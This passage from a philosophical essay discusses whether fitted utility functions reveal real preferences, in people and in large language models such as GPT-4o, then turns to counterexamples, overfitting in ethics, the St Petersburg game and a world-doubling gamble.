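AI researchers have also fitted utility functions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The risk of mistaking a utility function for real preferences is greater here, because nobody knows in advance whether these systems have any preferences.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, in both orders, and asked which they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a formula that treats the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average. If x and y have averages μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), the probability that a model chooses x is

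Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. When Mazeika and colleagues picked three outcomes at random, the largest models had less than a 1 per cent chance of preferring them in a circle (for example, A to B, B to C and C to A), compared with 25 per cent for random answers. They concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

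Their most striking results are exchange rates between lives. For each country, they fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the utilities of outcomes involving N lives. They reported that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The formula implies something weaker than a considered policy. At the exchange rate, the two outcomes have equal average utility, so the model should choose each of them half the time. A slight tendency can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.2 for both countries and every variance is 1. Japan's curve then has to be only about 0.46 higher (0.2 × ln(10)) to make one Japanese life equal to ten American ones. With equal numbers of lives, the model would choose the Japanese ones only 63 per cent of the time. This would be a bad way to make decisions about lives, but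 mostly because the number of lives has so little effect on the choice.

### Changing the form of the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o's preferences between countries were influenced by having to choose. They had it compare the same 11 countries in pairs on both a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, and a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but answered "No preference" every time on the five-point scale. They concluded that such answers are largely constructed in response to how the question is asked, and don't reveal stable preferences.

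A defender of the original result has some good replies. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so they didn't recalculate the exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues had also warned that the model might deny having a preference if asked outright. A manager can say she doesn't care about nationality and still favour one nationality whenever she has to choose between equally good candidates. Her choices would be evidence of bias, whatever she says, but they wouldn't show that she would hire a much worse candidate from the country she favours.

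The forced choices also leave some room for indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently took the money when the offer rose to $10,000, and the car when the offer fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues take "always A" to be the model's way of expressing indifference, and because they average over both orders, they count it as an even split. If GPT-4o had treated all countries this way, their method would have given the countries equal utilities. So the two papers together suggest that GPT-4o favours some countries when it has to choose, but not that it would favour them when it has another option.

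In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where these values conflict. When the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, they did so 48 to 100 per cent of the time.

They then checked whether each model's ranking of the values in the abstract matched the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in both, and about 0.7 when it could decline only on the abstract questions. This suggests that many of its forced answers were arbitrary, though some reflected firm priorities. But when models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few definite choices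 remained. Like the tenant, these models may have some definite preferences without a complete ranking.

Other research is divided on how much the answer format matters. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies of forced choice and reports that even the direction of its effect is disputed. Some results do hold when the format changes. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose one of three ways for each character to handle their emotions. More conscientious characters were less likely to express their real feelings, and this was still true when the model rated each strategy from 1 to 5 instead of choosing one.

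### When people adopt the measure

A simplified measure can also become accurate because people change to fit it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting where she finds a simpler version of them, usually a number, and she begins to reason with the simpler version instead. For example, she buys a step counter because she wants to be healthy, and ends up caring about the steps.

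The Soviet planners in the nail factory example still wanted useful nails, so they could see that counting nails had failed. But someone whose values have been captured may no longer want anything that would show her what is wrong with the number. Suppose she has a sore knee and should rest for a week. Before she bought the step counter, an economist who assumed that she wanted to take as many steps as possible would have wrongly predicted that she would go for a walk. A year later, the same prediction might be right. The utility function would then describe what she wants, but this is no evidence that it described what she wanted when she bought the counter.

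Purified preferences could become accurate in the same way. If an economist tells the tenant that she really prefers flat E, she may believe him, move in, and choose similar flats from then on. Her later choices would fit his ranking, but he would have helped create the preference he claimed to find.

### Evidence of something real

A realist about utilities can reply that all measurement starts with an abstraction. People once knew temperature mainly as the height of a liquid in a tube. When different kinds of thermometers gave similar readings, and those readings predicted when things would melt or boil, it became reasonable to believe they were measuring something real. If a utility function fitted to some choices also predicts many others, the best explanation may be that it has captured something real too.

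Mazeika and colleagues have evidence of this kind. The fitted utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, or put the questions after long passages about software. They also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity.

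The open questions are better evidence than the translations, because most of the other variations still made the model choose one of two options. If having to choose distorts the answers, it could distort them in every language. Consistency is also weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who always chose the less populous of two countries would never make circular choices, and we could fit a utility function to her answers that predicted new ones perfectly, in any language. The function would accurately describe how she answers, but it would be a mistake to call it the value she places on people's lives.

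It matters whether the utilities predict anything besides more answers to the same kind of question. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they had held back. They then asked each model to write essays and other texts for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. Other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. Texts written for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat texts written for one it had ranked low 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

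The models could have written better, since their texts won 76.8 per cent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard. They didn't ignore the outcomes entirely, because they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't be taken as evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that the preferences aren't real, since a person might sincerely prefer one charity to another and write an equally good essay for either.

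The size of a utility difference needs testing as well as its direction. Prices can test it. If one flight is worth $50 more to someone than another, she should still choose it when it costs $40 more, but not when it costs $60 more. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses listed prices to check whether six models give consistent judgements about what a described person would prefer. The models' judgements about flights, apartments and hotels were persistently inconsistent, particularly between different types of question. A comparable test of GPT-4o's exchange rates would let it divide a budget between projects that save different numbers of lives in different countries, with the option of treating all lives equally. If it still gave up ten American lives to save one Japanese life, the form of the question would be a much less plausible explanation.

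For a similar test with people, we could ask Clara how many years of a long life she would give up for various improvements, without mentioning any risk. If the improvements have the same relative values in her answers as in her gambles, that would be some evidence that her utilities measure more than her caution. We could also show the tenant that her preferences form a circle and ask her to revise them on several occasions, starting with a different pair of flats each time. If she always ends up with the same ranking, she may have had a settled preference that her habit of counting advantages obscured. If her ranking depends on which pair she sees first, there was probably no settled preference for the economist to find.

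## When does a counterexample from a toy scenario undermine a general theory?

A single counterexample can refute a general theory if the theory covers that case and people have judged the case correctly. This seems much quicker than testing the theory with many different questions. Philosophers disagree about how often counterexamples fail one of these conditions.

If someone claims that every F is a G, a single F that isn't a G, however strange, makes the claim false. The most famous example is from the theory of knowledge, where many philosophers once thought that knowing something means having a justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described a man, Smith, who has excellent evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have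 ten coins too. His belief is true and justified, but most readers think he doesn't know it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of this objection that requires only one possible way to fill in the story so that Smith has a justified true belief without knowledge. A reader who imagines that Smith's evidence was poor has thought of a different case, and the objection still stands.

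Scientists keep using models that they know fail in some cases. The Standard Model of particle physics leaves out gravity, but physicists use it because it describes the other fundamental forces so well. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers argues that moral philosophers can build models too. A moral law makes acts right or wrong, whereas a moral model takes a description of a situation and predicts which acts are right. For example, someone might believe that the right act is the one that actually has the best results. She can't see the future, so she chooses the act with the best foreseeable results. She already knows that this rule fails when something unforeseeable happens, so such a case is no objection to her using it.

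Someone who defends a theory by offering it as a model can no longer use it to settle cases outside its range. If she announces the limit only after hearing the counterexample, she needs a reason for it other than the counterexample.

### Can a theory outweigh an intuition?

In *What Good are Counterexamples?*, Weatherson (2003) asks whether philosophers gave up the old definition of knowledge too quickly. Theorists of knowledge usually drop a theory after one counterexample. Moral philosophers count it against utilitarianism that maximising utility often seems wrong, but they rarely reject the theory over one such case. Weatherson thinks the moral philosophers' policy is usually better, because intuitions can be wrong, as when slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years. He proposes judging a theory by four standards.

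- It should conflict with as few intuitions as possible. Weak intuitions count for less than strong ones, and many people think that obscure or fantastic cases do less damage. A conflict also matters less if we can explain why the intuition is mistaken.
- It shouldn't have unacceptable theoretical consequences. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes how people choose. As a theory of *good* choices, it would make the best option depend on which outcome we happened to treat as neutral.
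- Its concepts should be theoretically significant. People once called whales fish, but biologists have a more useful category if they leave whales out.
- It should be simple.

The old definition of knowledge does badly on the first standard, but Weatherson thinks it may do well enough on the other three to be correct.

A simple theory is not obviously more likely to be true. Neth's proxy, which counted only happiness, is simpler than one that counts happiness and beauty, but it is a worse account of someone who values both. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, gives a reason to prefer simplicity that doesn't assume the world is simple. Some of our verdicts about cases are probably wrong, and a complicated theory makes it too easy to fit the wrong ones. If each of fifty verdicts independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all fifty are right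 is about 8 per cent.

Scientists call the mistake overfitting. Suppose that y always equals x, and that we measure y as 1, 2, 3 and 5 when x is 1, 2, 3 and 4. The last measurement is wrong. The curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)/6 goes through all four points, while the best straight line, y = 1.3x − 0.5, misses all of them. But when x is 10, the line gives 12.5 and the curve gives 94. The curve predicts much worse because it has enough terms to fit every measurement, including the wrong one.

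Williamson thinks philosophers did something similar after Gettier. Each time someone found a counterexample to their definition of knowledge, they added another clause. He compares this to ancient astronomers adding epicycles whenever a planet wasn't where their model predicted.

### False counterexamples

Williamson worries more about mistakes that nearly everyone makes in judging cases than about random mistakes, which other philosophers will notice. In *Heuristics* (Williamson, 2023), he argues that we judge many cases by rules of thumb that work well enough in everyday life but sometimes produce what he calls "fool's counterexamples".

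One of these heuristics is to add up the reasons for and against something. Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 12 at random, and you have to guess whether it is even. One reliable informant tells you it is 2, 4, 6 or 7, and another tells you it is 7, 8, 10 or 12. Each report on its own is a reason to guess "even", because it makes an even number 75 per cent likely, but together they prove that the number is 7. Kagan's additive fallacy is a similar mistake about moral factors.

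Another heuristic is that small changes don't matter. Losing one hair never seems to make anyone bald, but if it never did, nobody could become bald by losing all of them. Greco (2025), in *Timothy Williamson Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, calls Williamson a "paradigmatic bullet biter", someone who accepts the strange consequences of his theories. Williamson accepts that a single hair marks the boundary between being bald and not.

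If heuristics contradict one another, or even themselves, then even a true theory will conflict with some of their verdicts and seem to have counterexamples. But a defender could use this to dismiss any case she dislikes. Williamson therefore sets four tasks for anyone who wants to save the definition of knowledge as justified true belief by explaining away Gettier's case. She must identify the heuristic, give independent evidence that people use it, show that it produces the verdict that Smith lacks knowledge, and explain why "knowledge" still refers to justified true belief when people don't use the word that way. He knows of no promising attempt at any of these.

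The first three tasks also apply in ethics. A utilitarian who blames a heuristic for our reaction to Transplant should be able to identify it and show that it misleads us in other cases too. In *Explaining Away Intuitions*, Ichikawa agrees that explaining an intuition away is harder than philosophers have sometimes realised, but he thinks they have often exaggerated how important it is.

Some readers think Williamson is too willing to find mistakes. One comment on Leiter's blog post *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025) grants that people misuse words, but says we can usually recognise misuse as a departure from how competent speakers talk. If competent speakers consistently use a word one way, a theory of its meaning should explain that use. This objection seems even stronger when a theory is about someone's preferences. If she understands a choice, thinks about it carefully and keeps giving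 the same answer, that answer may be all the theory has to get right. Williamson's warning applies better when the theory is about facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks.

### Overfitting in ethics

Powers gives the example of Kant, who held that we must always treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. This principle doesn't distinguish between men and women, but Kant also accepted that husbands were superior to their wives. Powers suggests seeing this belief as an extra term in a moral model, which makes the model agree with what most people around Kant believed about marriage. The altered model also implies that inequality in pay and public life is acceptable. Kant couldn't easily tell that the belief about marriage was false, but he might have noticed that he was complicating a simple principle to accommodate it.

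Powers worries that moral philosophers still do this. The index of a book by Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under "trolley problem". In one of them, a tractor is also heading for the five people, and if the trolley is turned, it will hit someone whose body will stop the tractor. A philosopher looking for an exceptionless moral law has to get this case right, but someone modeling when we may harm one person to save many could leave it out. Powers recommends fitting models mainly to cases that we can generate by a simple rule and evaluate in the same way.

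This would discourage philosophers from adding a clause about tractors. It probably wouldn't have helped Kant, whose false belief was about ordinary marriages rather than an elaborate invented case. Powers admits that errors are harder to detect in ethics than in science. A weather forecaster can check her forecast against the weather, but there is no comparable way to check a verdict about a trolley case.

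### Answering the case as stated

The blogger Scott Alexander recommends considering the least convenient possible world, meaning the one where your way of avoiding the question doesn't work. That seems to conflict with all this caution. He discusses a version of Transplant in which a doctor could kill a traveller to save ten patients. Someone answered that the doctor shouldn't, because the patients' bodies would reject the organs. Alexander asked what the doctor should do if everyone were compatible.

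The question can also reveal what someone's view depends on. A person might say he doesn't give to the poor because aid does more harm than good. We can ask whether he would give to a charity he knew was effective. If he still wouldn't, his doubts about aid weren't his real reason.

A reader can answer a case as stated and still distrust the answer. The doctor's defender should first decide whether it would be right to kill a compatible traveller. She can then ask how reliable her judgement is about a situation so unlike any she has known. She shouldn't reject the traveller's death as a counterexample because of a medical problem that the author has ruled out. The same rule applies to critics, who can't use the verdict of a reader who has imagined the case incorrectly.

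A defender may appeal to the missing details if the argument is about what people should actually do. *Objections to Utilitarianism and Responses* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) argues that a real doctor would have no good reason to think that this killing, unlike most, would turn out well, so the risk of disaster would make it wrong by utilitarian standards too. This is a good answer to someone who fears that utilitarian doctors would kill their patients, but not to someone who stipulates that the doctor knows the killing will do more good than harm.

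Chappell and his co-authors recognise that outlandish cases may need a different response. They suggest debunking the intuition, showing that rival theories do no better, or accepting the counterintuitive verdict and arguing that the theory's advantages outweigh it.

### Six questions to ask about a counterexample

We can combine these points into six questions. It makes sense to ask them in order, because the answers to the first three may show that the case isn't a counterexample.

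1. What does the theory claim, and over what range? A model can survive failures outside its range.
2. Does the theory really give the alleged verdict once we describe the case fully? The last apple was no problem for a utility function that took the guest's manners into account.
3. Are readers judging that case, or one they have filled in differently?
4. Does the verdict survive when we put back the details that the author removed? If the same problem arises in ordinary life, we can't blame it on the strangeness of the case. If it doesn't, the case may still refute a universal claim, but it has less bearing on practice.
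5. How do rival theories fare? A case that embarrasses every theory equally is no reason to prefer one of them.
6. What would it cost to repair the theory? A change that also solves other problems is promising. One that only handles this case may be overfitting.

A theory's defender shouldn't rely too heavily on the fifth question. Another comment on Leiter's post imagines someone who has studied only Euclid's geometry and doubts one of its axioms. Although she knows of no other geometry, she can suspend judgement until someone works one out. Similarly, a counterexample might give us good reason to stop believing a theory before we have a replacement.

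### The St Petersburg game

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chances of winning these prizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each possible prize adds $1 to your average winnings. There is no limit to the number of tosses, so the average is infinite. Someone who always maximised her expected money would pay everything she owned to play once, despite a 75 per cent chance of winning $4 or less.

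Nobody could offer this game. If the bank could pay no more than 2³⁰ dollars (about $1.07 billion), the average payout would be only $31. The first thirty prizes would still add $1 each to the average, and all the longer runs of tails together would add another $1.

The theory was that a rational person should always choose the gamble with the highest expected money. That claim covers every gamble, including impossible ones, so the game's impossibility isn't a good enough reason to dismiss the case. The theory also clearly implies that a rational person should pay any price to play.

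The third question is harder, because readers may not believe that a bank could have unlimited funds. Someone who assumes the bank has about a billion dollars could refuse to pay $100 for the game even if she cared only about expected money, so her refusal would not be evidence against the theory.

The St Petersburg game requires a bank with unlimited money, but the same problem arises without one. Suppose a woman's only wealth is $10,000 in savings, and someone offers to toss a coin for it. If she wins, she gains $10,100, and if she loses, she has nothing. She would gain $50 on average, but it seems reasonable to refuse. The St Petersburg game exaggerates a fault that the theory of maximizing expected money also has in ordinary life, so it was right to give the theory up. Expected money is still a useful guide to small bets, particularly for people who face plenty of other risks.

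The usual repair goes back to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who suggested in the eighteenth century that the utility of money is its logarithm, which makes each extra dollar worth less than the last. If we consider only the prize, winning 2ⁿ dollars has a utility of ln(2ⁿ), or n × ln(2). The expected utility of the game is then

ln(2) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2 × ln(2) = ln(4)

which is the utility of $4 for certain. If we include what the player already owns, someone with $1,000 should pay at most about $11 to play, and a millionaire at most about $21. These prices seem sensible. The repair also explains why the woman shouldn't bet her savings, so it isn't just an exception for one strange game.

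However, the problem returns if we make the prizes larger. Suppose you win e^(2ⁿ) dollars if the first heads comes on toss n, where e is about 2.718. The logarithm of this prize is 2ⁿ, so its utility doubles with each toss, just as the money did in the original game. The first five prizes are roughly $7, $55, $3,000, $8.9 million and $79 trillion. The expected utility is infinite again, and someone with logarithmic utility would give up all but her last cent to play, even though she would have a 75 per cent chance of winning no more than about $55.

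The same trick works for any utility function that has no upper limit, because we can always find prizes whose utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the axioms of expected utility theory apply to gambles with infinitely many prizes, they rule out a game of infinite value. A sure dollar lies between nothing and the game, so under continuity some chance of playing should be as good as the dollar. But if the game has infinite expected utility, so does any chance of playing it, however small. The larger prizes therefore refute logarithmic utility as an account of every possible gamble, but not expected utility theory, which a person can keep by putting an upper limit on her utility.

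A ceiling on the utility of money raises very few problems. Suppose that having nothing has a utility of 0 and that having a billion dollars already gives someone 99 per cent of the highest possible utility. She would then refuse to trade the billion for a 98 per cent chance of any larger fortune and a 2 per cent chance of nothing. Few people would think she was making a mistake.

### Doubling the world

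A ceiling is harder to accept when the prize is other people's lives. *The train to crazy town* discusses a gamble it credits to the philosopher Thomas Hurka. You can press a button that has a 51 per cent chance of creating a new world and doubling total utility, and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. If you survive, you can press it again.

Let the value of the present world be 1 and the value of destroying it be 0.

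| Presses | Chance of survival | Value if the world survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | about 0.12% | 1,024 | about 1.22 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 7.2 |

Each press raises the expected value by 2 per cent. Ten presses raise it by about 22 per cent, but almost certainly kill everyone.

People often use this gamble to argue against maximising expected utility, but whether the argument works depends on what they mean by utility. If the numbers only represent someone's preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's do, she can refuse to press without violating any axiom. If she refuses, the doubled world is worth less than 1/0.51, or about 1.96, times as much to her as the present one. She might still agree that it contains exactly twice as much well-being, just as Clara's utilities differed from her well-being. So the gamble counts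 only against the view that utility is something like total well-being and that we should always maximise its expected amount.

That theory recommends the first press, but not pressing forever. Someone who never stopped would be certain to destroy the world eventually, so her plan would have an expected value of zero. But stopping after eleven presses is better than stopping after ten, stopping after twelve is better still, and so on, so the theory has no best plan. If she planned to stop after ten and the world survived, the theory would still imply that she should press again.

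A utilitarian could try to explain away our reluctance to press the button. We can picture the death of everyone we know more easily than twice as much happiness as there has ever been. Nobody could be confident that the chance of success was 51 per cent rather than 49, and at 49 per cent pressing would be a mistake. Pressing it also risks killing people who never agreed to the gamble, for the sake of people who don't yet exist.

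In the least convenient possible world, we know the odds for certain, so we have to set aside doubts about them. We can test the other explanations by changing the case. Suppose two distant planets, each with as many people as ours, are about to be destroyed. You can save one for certain, or take a 51 per cent chance of saving both and a 49 per cent chance of saving neither. The numbers are the same as in the button case, but nobody has to kill or create anyone. A reader who would take the risk with the planets but wouldn't press the button doesn't object to maximising the expected total. If she would save one planet for certain, she probably does object to the risk itself.

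The problem is much less obvious in ordinary decisions. Suppose a health service makes 10,000 choices between saving one person for certain and a 51 per cent chance of saving two. If the risks are independent, always taking the chance would save 10,200 people on average, with about a 98 per cent probability of saving more than 10,000. With the button, one failure wipes out all the earlier successes. So the button, unlike the St Petersburg game, may not reveal a fault that also appears in everyday choices. It could still refute the claim that we should maximise expected well-being in every possible case.

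Rival theories have trouble with the button too. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², a 51 per cent chance counts as about 26 per cent. Pressing is then worth about 0.52 times the world's current value, so someone following the rule would not press. But if each press quadrupled the world's value instead of doubling it, pressing would be worth about 1.04 times the current value, and the rule would recommend it. We could avoid this by never accepting any risk of destruction, but then we would have to refuse to double the world's value even if the risk were one in a trillion.

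A utilitarian might accept that we should press the button, and argue that the alternatives are worse. The blogger Sam Atis accepts the utilitarian verdict on Transplant but has more trouble with the button, and asks which principles would let him accept the first verdict but not the second. *The train to crazy town* argues that there probably aren't any, since all these verdicts follow from the same idea of weighing everyone's interests impartially. Alexander had a similar difficulty with other consequences of utilitarianism. He worked out a position that might avoid them, but added, "I'm not sure I want to play the philosophy game."

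The economist Tyler Cowen argues that this problem is unavoidable for any theory that counts utility and can compare every pair of options. If we keep adding utility to an option that is worse than another in every other way, either it eventually becomes the better option, so enough utility can outweigh anything else, or the additions count for so little that it never catches up. The second outcome requires a ceiling on the total value of all the additions. It isn't enough for each addition to count for less than the last, because that was already true of money under logarithmic utility, and larger prizes overcame it.

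Suppose the value of the world has a ceiling, so that the first ten billion happy people contribute 1/2, the next ten billion contribute 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. If there are ten billion people now, pressing the button is worth 0.51 × 3/4, or about 0.38. This is less than 1/2, so we shouldn't press. But suppose a hundred billion happy people also live on distant planets. The ten billion people here would then add only 1/2048, about a thousandth of what they would add alone. The drawback of a ceiling is that how much we should sacrifice to save them would depend on how many people live on planets we will never see.

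Giving some weight to other moral theories doesn't necessarily help. *The train to crazy town* points out that if we combine theories by weighing their recommendations, the one with the largest stakes can still outweigh the rest. It favours dropping the assumption that we can compare every pair of options. Different values may sometimes be impossible to rank, and then we have to rely on judgement.

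Cowen suggests that utilitarianism is only a "mid-scale theory", useful for questions about rent control or tariffs but not for telling one person how to live or for evaluating the whole of nature. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that we should be more ambitious.

Cowen's suggestion seems reasonable if utilitarianism is a model, and it doesn't require a special exception for the button. But it doesn't help us decide whether to press the button, and we would still have to decide where the model's range ends. Rent control is clearly inside that range, and the button is clearly outside it. Governments also have to decide how much to spend on reducing a small risk of human extinction, and it is less clear whether that decision falls within the range.
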